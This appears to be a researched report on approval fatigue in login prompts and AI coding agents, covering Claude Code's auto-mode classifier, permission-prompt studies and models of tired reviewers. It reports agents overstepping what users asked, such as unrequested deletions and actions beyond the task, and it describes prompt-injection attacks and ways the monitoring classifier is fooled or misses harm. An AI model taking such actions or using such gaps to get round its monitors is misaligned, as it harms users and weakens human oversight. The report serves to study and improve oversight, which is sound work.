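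A company can also limit the number of requests. Rachel Tobac, a social engineering expert, told Vice after the Uber intrusion that she recommended both limits and alerts. A limit ends a long flood like the one the Uber intruder claimed to have sent. But in Cisco's data, most people who accepted did so within five requests, so a limit of ten would have come too late for them.

A login request that the user refuses may mean that someone has stolen the password, because the system sends a request only after someone has entered the right one. CISA recommends that organisations investigate refused requests. Weinert explains how a company can automate part of this. If a suspicious login attempt fails to get approval, Microsoft's system raises the user's risk level, and the company can make the user choose a new password. After that, the attacker can no longer trigger requests with the old one.

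Each login request the Uber contractor received before accepting one was a warning of this kind. Uber says its monitoring helped it identify the incident quickly, but doesn't say whether anyone noticed those requests before the attacker got in.

### What number matching does not stop

Number matching fails if the attacker can tell the user which number to enter. Weinert recognised this in 2022 and wrote that users shouldn't accept a number sent through another channel, but some do. *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), from the login company Okta, describes fake login pages that attackers control while they talk to the victim on the phone. Attackers can change the page to fit their story, so a request that would otherwise look suspicious seems to be part of the call. According to Okta's researchers, cited in Help Net Security's *Okta users under attack* (2026), the caller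 can simply ask the user to enter a specific number.

If the Uber intruder did pose as an IT worker on WhatsApp, he could also have sent the contractor the number to enter, so number matching would have made his attack harder but might not have stopped it.

Other attacks don't depend on a user mistakenly approving a strange login. Cisco Talos' *State-of-the-art phishing* describes attacks in which the attacker's website sits between the user and the real one. The user approves what looks like their own login, and the attacker's website copies the authentication cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that attackers paid employees to approve requests, and a willing employee can easily type a number if the request requires one.

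The Board ranks the common methods from least to most secure in roughly this order.

| Method | What the user does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Text message or phone call | Enters a code sent to the phone | Phishing and theft of the phone number |
| Approval without a number | Presses a button | Floods of requests and user error |
| Number matching | Copies a number from the login screen | Phishing, including by phone |
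| Passkey, security key or smart card | Uses a cryptographic key | Attackers may target the setup instead |

CISA therefore treats number matching as an interim measure and recommends the phishing-resistant methods in the last row. A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only with the real website's domain, as Techzine explains. It won't work on a fake site, even if a caller has convinced the user that the site is real.

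SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Okta says this protects users who are required to log in with passkeys or its own product, FastPass. The requirement matters because a caller could steer the user towards a weaker method if the company still allowed one. Cisco Talos reports that adoption has also been slow.

Attackers have also started to adapt to passkeys. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who target the step where a user registers a new passkey. An attacker who registered their own passkey on someone else's account could log in without sending the owner any more approval requests.

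### Approving a login and approving a command

Number matching works against floods partly because login requests are easy to judge. People know whether they are logging in, so they don't have to investigate anything. Number matching only ensures that they can't approve a request without looking at the login screen.

Someone who reviews an AI agent's command may not know whether it should be approved. Suppose the finance officer had to type the last two digits of each claim's amount before she could allow a payment. This would prevent accidental approvals and show that she had looked at the amount, but she could still copy the digits from a fraudulent claim without noticing that the receipt was forged.

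Requiring the officer to enter a number wouldn't keep the attacker out either. In a login attack, the number normally appears only on the thief's screen, where the user can't see it. But the agent's requests all appear on the officer's own screen, including any that an attacker caused by hiding instructions in a receipt, so she would always have the right number.

Refused claims are also harder to interpret than refused logins. A user who refuses a login they didn't start gives the company good reason to suspect a stolen password. The officer usually refuses a claim because of a missing receipt or an honest mistake, so the company can't treat every refusal as a sign of attack.

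The extra details in a login request are a more useful model for agent approvals than the number. The login system supplies the location and application, and although an attacker can disguise the location, they can't write the description. The expense agent writes its own explanations, so the officer would learn more from the original receipt and the supplier's bank details on file than from copying a number from the agent's summary.

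## Coding agents: permission prompts that users stop reading

A coding agent writes and changes software for a developer. It edits files, runs commands and installs other people's code, and it often has to ask the developer for permission. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published detailed figures on how people answer these permission prompts. The figures come from ordinary use and from an experiment with planted commands, and neither involved anyone deliberately flooding developers with requests.

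### How one session produces dozens of prompts

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent searches the code, changes two files, runs the tests, installs a missing package, runs the tests again and records the change in the project's history. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that it could read files in its starting folder without asking. This small job takes six prompts. If the fix doesn't work, each new attempt adds at least two more, for the edit and the test run, so twenty more attempts add at least forty.

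A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that permission prompts defeat the point of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

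### What a 97% approval rate means

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

Many users also avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

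Anthropic's users approved 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone can't show whether they read them. Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a developer who read every prompt and never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of them, more than Anthropic's users did, and a developer who read nothing would approve 100%.

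The contrast with plans is suggestive, but developers have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot many of the more common problems in a plan, and correcting the plan makes the commands that follow more likely to be fine. The 39% shows that people push back when they get a question they can judge, but it doesn't measure how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

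The allow-rules are better evidence that people don't read each command, because someone who approves every Python program in advance has decided not to review each one. That can be sensible if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything important. Anthropic's figures don't separate users who run agents in a sandbox from the rest.

### What developers say about their own reviewing

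Wu and colleagues' survey of developers supports part of Anthropic's interpretation. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

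Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

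Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners similar questions, allowing several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee wary of deletions described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive even though it was working in a confined environment.

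Neither sample is representative, and people may overstate how careful they are. Some developers also supervise in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have switched from reading prompts to watching the agent work.

### The study of 1,053 testers

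To test people's reviewing directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The altered prompt was a planted test item, a known harmful item that researchers put into a review queue to see whether people catch it.

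Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its alternative to permission prompts, in which a language model classifier decides whether to allow or block each action. The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

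| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers added very little to the classifier. If a block by either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Reviewers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

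The gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is too large to be an accident of sampling, but there are several reasons not to apply the figures directly to everyday work:

- The testers were not working on their own code. Someone with nothing to lose may approve a deletion that they would refuse on their own computer. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.
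- Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% could depend heavily on one or two of them.
- The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused.
- Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

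An independent experiment produced a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of those 7 actions.

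Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, including the money, data or recipient involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so people had no long run of harmless requests to get used to. The actions were easier to understand than shell commands, though some were less clearly wrong. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only a fifth let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. People can evidently review an agent's actions much better than Anthropic's testers did, at least over 18 prompts.

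### Whether fatigue caused the misses

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but the published design doesn't prove that the earlier prompts caused the drop.

To prove that testers paid less attention as prompts accumulated, Anthropic would have had to randomize whether each tester met the dangerous command as, say, the fifth prompt or the fifty-fifth. Anthropic says only that the command appeared "partway through each session". If it appeared after a certain amount of time, testers who clicked without reading would have seen more prompts by then than those who read each one. The group with 50 or more prompts would then contain a larger share of testers who never read them, and its block rate would be lower even if nobody's attention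 had changed. Anthropic also doesn't report the size of the groups.

Even if fatigue caused the whole fall in the blocking rate, it explains few of the misses. If everyone had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, about 874 dangerous commands would still have got through, instead of 910. Most testers who missed the command would probably have missed it at the start too. They may already have had the habit of approving from earlier work, as people seem to with login requests, or they may not have understood the command. Shorter sessions would not help much with either problem.

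An attacker therefore hardly needs to flood a developer with requests. Suppose hidden instructions made a coding agent ask to run one dangerous command. If users behaved like these testers, most would approve it the first time.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. Most actions never reach its classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project, where the developer can usually undo the changes. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode disables rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

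The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. As Anthropic described it in March, the check has two stages. The first is a quick yes or no that errs on the side of blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The finance officer in the expense example lacks the first protection, because she sees the agent's account of a claim before she sees the receipt.

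The classifier has to work out from this record whether the user authorised the action. If a user says "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code) and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server, auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Other default rules cover actions such as switching off security logs, searching for passwords and changing a live system.

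Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even if the user asks for them. One is data exfiltration, which means sending private code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it stops instead.

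This fallback gives the decision to a person just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. Zvi points out in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* that when prompts are rare, a user who gets one knows that something triggered it, but he expects some people to click yes anyway. Yan's experiment gives some support to that expectation. In another version, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions itself and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more than the 40% among users who saw every action. Anthropic has published no figures on how people answer the prompts that follow repeated blocks.

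Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to *PSA* (Hall, 2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in a configuration for health data, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's safety figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well auto mode works in its other apps.

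### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It began with sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model then graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

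At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because the classifier had just blocked something, auto mode's percentage would fall without any gain in safety. Anthropic doesn't explain how the systems flag sessions or say how many sessions of each kind there were.

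The users also chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic's customer stories, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would have more serious accidents even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study with planted commands.

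### Tests of auto mode by outsiders

In Anthropic's own study, 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of a harder set, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

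*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, targeted this weakness with 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The requests made the user's goal clear but often left open which items the agent could touch or how much damage was acceptable. According to the summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%).

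The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so the 81% does not measure how often the classifier fails in everyday use. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, so some of the harmful actions may never have reached it. A language model labelled the actions and people checked its labels. Anthropic has since changed auto mode. But developers do give vague instructions, and a classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands can evidently do far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

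Auto mode's source code is not public, so outsiders can only test it from inside Claude Code, as *Ajar* (2026) notes. In that comparison of defences, auto mode allowed every action when the researchers put the instruction in the user's own message. Anthropic intends the classifier to respect users' requests, so it may do little to protect a user who has pasted in harmful instructions without understanding them.

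Anthropic's strongest claim is about prompt injection. The company commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against those models only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the checks, the test provides very little evidence about how well the classifier works.

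The same test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so automatic review seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Despite the perfect score on 72 attacks, other attacks can still work. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that defeated it in 60–80% of a handful of attempts. Crosley concludes that developers should instead rely on isolating the agent and limiting its network access.

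The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, had reached a similar view when Anthropic announced the change. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doesn't see how auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions include fetching a second, malicious package as a normal step in running the tests. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

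### Other ways of asking

Some coding agents ask users to approve larger units of work. Devin, for example, asks the user to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. The survey finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common prompts show only a command on one line.

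The 39% rejection rate suggests that people would take such a question seriously. But a plan can't include an instruction that the agent hasn't read yet. If a web page takes over the agent halfway through the task, the user has already approved the plan, so something else has to stop the harmful step.

Other designs restrict what the agent can do. Yan describes how Codex combines approval settings and fixed rules with a sandbox. According to Salerno and colleagues, GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate branch (a copy of the code) but can't change the main branch directly. These limits leave the user with fewer dangerous requests to judge.

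A vendor can also limit how much access users grant when they click without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. ConLeash, the experimental system tested in that paper, kept the button but limited each approval to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version gave the agent unlimited use of the tool.

Asking people to set their own rules in advance worked less well. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules for when the assistant could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask each time, and people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the people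 who approved or refused each action.

Salerno and colleagues also advise vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired. Treating them this way would matter even more if an agent learned from the approvals.

### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, although it reported much better figures, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

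The company had just reported that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, which makes this sound odd, but the testers were clicking through a session in which nothing seemed to be at stake. The Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's account picks out the sessions that could do serious damage and checks each action by hand. He knows the systems, and his sessions usually last about twenty minutes. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads every code review that Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague.

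Both engineers sensibly save their attention for a few decisions they understand, but nobody has measured how many dangerous commands such a reviewer catches. The nearest figure comes from Yan's experiment, where people refused only 59.6% of the requests they should have refused, even though they had just eighteen plainly worded requests to judge.

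## A model of reviewer fatigue: when more review makes an agent less safe

If reviewers become less careful as requests pile up, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks only about its riskiest actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with simple mathematics. Its results come from a simulation that assumes how quickly reviewers tire, and Turan doesn't test that assumption on people.

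### How reliability falls with each review

The model gives the reviewer's reliability after *l* reviews as:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, l − C))

- **r(l)** is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action that comes up as review number *l*.
- **C** is capacity, the number of reviews a person can do before starting to tire.
- **s** is the rate of decline, the reliability lost with each review after that.
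- **r_min** is the floor, the reliability that remains however tired the reviewer is.

With C = 25, s = 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability is 98% at review 26, 60% at review 45, and 20% from review 65 onwards.

As an illustration, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, one of them dangerous and equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. If the reviewer sees all 100, the chance of catching it is:

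- Reviews 1 to 25: 25 × 1 = 25
- Reviews 26 to 65: 40 × 0.59 on average = 23.6
- Reviews 66 to 100: 35 × 0.2 = 7
- Overall: 55.6 ÷ 100 = 55.6%

Now suppose a filter escalates only 25 of the actions and allows the rest. The reviewer never tires, so they catch the dangerous action whenever the filter includes it. If the filter does so more than 55.6% of the time, the smaller queue is safer than full review. A longer queue needs a better filter:

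| Actions escalated | Chance of catching the dangerous action if it is in the queue | How often the filter must include it to match full review |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% |
| 75 | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

A filter that chose 25 actions at random for review would include the dangerous one only a quarter of the time, so full review would be much safer. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, but no one reviews the actions that the filter allows. Shortening the queue helps only if the filter removes mostly harmless actions.

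In the model, harmless actions reduce safety only when they come before the dangerous one and tire the reviewer. If reviewers could read the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would take time but wouldn't reduce safety. But an agent that stops at an approval gate usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its reviewer often can't reorder the requests.

### The test on 125 actions

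Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard cases. Some look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of packages that the developer can download again. Others contain a disguised destructive command. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The filter escalates every action that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

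Turan first looked for the best threshold assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. The penalty was 1 point for escalating a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needs approval, and 50 for allowing an action that should be blocked. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. This follows largely from the chosen penalties, since allowing a single action that should be blocked adds more points than escalating all 42 safe ones.

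Once the reviewer can tire, escalating everything is no longer the safest policy. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, shows what would happen if the filter escalated only the 83 actions that needed approval or blocking.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass under full review | Dangerous actions that pass with a perfect filter |
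|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% | 52% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% | 37% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% | 14% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer reviews every action. Turan describes safety as an inverted U, which rises as the agent asks more often and then falls as the reviewer tires.

These failure rates are high mainly because two thirds of the test set counts as dangerous, which is far more than the simulated reviewer can handle. As the last column shows, even a perfect filter would let through 37% at a capacity of 25. Turan instead attributes the rates to a weak filter. The filter does have one important weakness, because some dangerous actions get such low scores that it would have to escalate practically everything to catch them all.

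The same imbalance distorts the filter's overall score of 0.374, which is the share of dangerous actions among those it allows, averaged across all thresholds. On this set, a random filter would score about 0.66, and even a filter that ranked every action correctly would score about 0.30. The filter therefore ranks actions better than it appears to from its score alone.

The 64% is not a good target for a company to copy. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, a filter that ranks actions this well could escalate far fewer and still catch most of the dangerous ones. The percentage also counts every action that "needs approval" as dangerous, though a careful reviewer might rightly approve many of them, so the 42% that pass are not all harmful.

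In a simulated flooding attack, a reviewer who was asked about most routine actions began approving a hidden malicious one much sooner than a reviewer who was asked about few. The simulation seems to assume that the filter always escalates the malicious action to the reviewer. This assumption favors escalating fewer actions, because a filter that escalates less is also more likely to miss the attack.

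### Disagreement over what counts as risky

The model depends on labels for which actions are dangerous, and people disagree about that. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who follows rules strictly. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions.

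This is weak evidence about people. Turan gave the simulated reviewers different attitudes to risk, so the score partly measures how differently the model played those roles. Turan acknowledges that the simulated reviewers are only a proxy for human ones, and that using one person's labels as the reference is hard to reconcile with a finding that no single correct label exists.

However, human evidence from a similar task supports the same conclusion. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students when an assistant should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. They agreed unanimously on 79 of 156 scenarios and split two to one on 70. On a comparable scale, their agreement was 0.54 on whether the assistant should act at all and 0.44 on all four responses.

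Some of the disagreement was about what an instruction permits. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, such as checking a calendar for conflicts when the assistant proposed moving a meeting. All ten AI models that Pochampally tested were much less likely to act in these cases, but in 8 of the 12, most of the students still thought the assistant should go ahead.

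Written rules may help reviewers agree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals who used a safety protocol to label the actions of phone-operating agents reached a kappa of about 0.75. They judged whether behaviour was safe, not whether an agent should have asked first, so the protocol may not explain all of the difference in agreement.

Disagreement about which actions are unsafe can matter as much as fatigue. Turan's pragmatic reviewer considered 38 of the 125 actions unsafe to run without asking, while the cautious one counted 80. If each had a capacity of 25 and a filter that perfectly matched their own judgement, the pragmatic reviewer would miss about 5% of the actions they considered dangerous, and the cautious reviewer about 35%. Their capacity is the same, but the cautious reviewer's filter would send more than twice as many actions for review.

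### Learning to defer to limited or tired experts

Turan's idea builds on learning to defer, a field that studies how an AI system should decide whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a person. A simple system gives a person every question it is unsure about. A system that learns to defer also estimates whether the person is likely to answer better than it would.

Most of this research treats human accuracy as fixed, and much of it ignores how many cases a person can handle. If one expert were better than everyone else, such a system would send that expert every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a method called DeCCaF, which works in three steps:

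1. One model estimates how likely the AI system is to judge a case correctly.
2. Another estimates how likely each expert is to be right about that case, using their past decisions.
3. A planning program distributes the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of mistakes, without exceeding any expert's limit.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The analysts can take only a limited number of cases, but they don't tire, so they are as accurate on their last case as on their first. DeCCaF can assign each case, but it can't identify the point at which another case would make an analyst less accurate.

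*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds expert fatigue to learning to defer. In its system, FALCON, an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Only cases that the system passes to the expert add to the workload. FALCON learns by trial and error over simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images, using both the current image and the number the expert has already judged. It also keeps the expert's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit.

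FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods on all four image collections. On Cifar100, a standard collection, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across different divisions of work, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. Its lead on the other three was between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. Accounting for fatigue helped mainly when fatigue was severe. The lead on Cifar100 grew to about 5 points when the simulated experts tired quickly and the methods could train on that pattern of fatigue, but it was less than 1 point when the experts barely tired.

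FALCON can also handle a tired expert better than an approval filter can, because the AI system classifies any image it doesn't send to the expert, perhaps more accurately than the tired expert would. Turan's filter lets an action run if it doesn't send it to the reviewer. An agent's designers could copy FALCON more closely by having software block some actions, instead of only allowing them or sending them for review.

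These systems also need to know which past decisions were right. A bank may eventually learn that an application was fraudulent, and an image collection has reference labels, but a company that refuses an agent's command may never find out whether the command would have done harm. Turan therefore limits the argument to decisions that depend on judgement and have delayed consequences, and recommends that anyone with objective results measure whether the person or the software is more accurate.

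Two newer papers consider other factors in deciding whether to ask a person. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for asking depends on how busy the experts already are, and the system has to learn from answers that arrive late and cover only the cases it referred to them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a limited review budget should go to cases where a person can correct a serious mistake with reasonable effort, which may not be the riskiest ones. In its test, ranking cases this way performed about as well as ranking by risk on one measure and better on another, though the second result depends on assumptions about which mistakes people can correct. Turan similarly suggests that a future filter should escalate actions based on how much review is likely to help.

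### Whether real reviewers tire like this

The inverted U follows from Turan's assumption that every review beyond a certain number makes the next one worse. The best evidence from working experts doesn't fit that assumption. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably fall over the course of 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes.

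They also got faster and raised fewer false alarms. At the start of a session, they spent an average of 74 seconds on each woman's mammograms and recalled 4.7% of women for more tests. By the 200th woman, they spent 55 seconds and recalled 3.2%. The results could still hide a modest decline in detection. If the trend was steady, the odds of catching a cancer would be about a fifth lower by the 200th case at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. But in Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has lost 80% of their reliability by the 65th case.

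Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this question in real working conditions. One reported that radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found no such decline. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but their false alarms fell by much more.

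None of these people were approving an agent's commands. The English specialists read mammograms for a living and chose their own pace and breaks, whereas a developer gets permission prompts in the middle of other work and may not understand them. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though fatigue may not have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues compare their curve with a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a much gentler decline than Turan's.

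Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is clearly too optimistic, as the paper acknowledges. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge just twelve requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had put the full invoice data in the file it asked to send. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the original instruction and an organised account of the earlier steps approved 24%.

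Better information could help a reviewer more than a shorter queue. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier illustration starts at 45% reliability, as with the conventional prompt, and tires at the same rate to the same floor. If they reviewed all 100 actions, they would catch the dangerous one about 28% of the time. A filter that escalated 25 actions and included the dangerous one 80% of the time would raise this to 36%. Giving the reviewer the fuller account as well would raise it to 61%.

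People also took twice as long with the fuller account, a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. Turan's formula counts every review equally, so it can't represent the possibility that 25 difficult decisions are more tiring than 50 easy ones. It also doesn't account for reviewers recovering during breaks.

### What a study of real reviewers would have to measure

Approval records alone are not enough to estimate r(l). In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of whether the code had improved, which would also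 lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The changes also took place over months, while Turan's formula describes a reviewer who tires as a queue grows.

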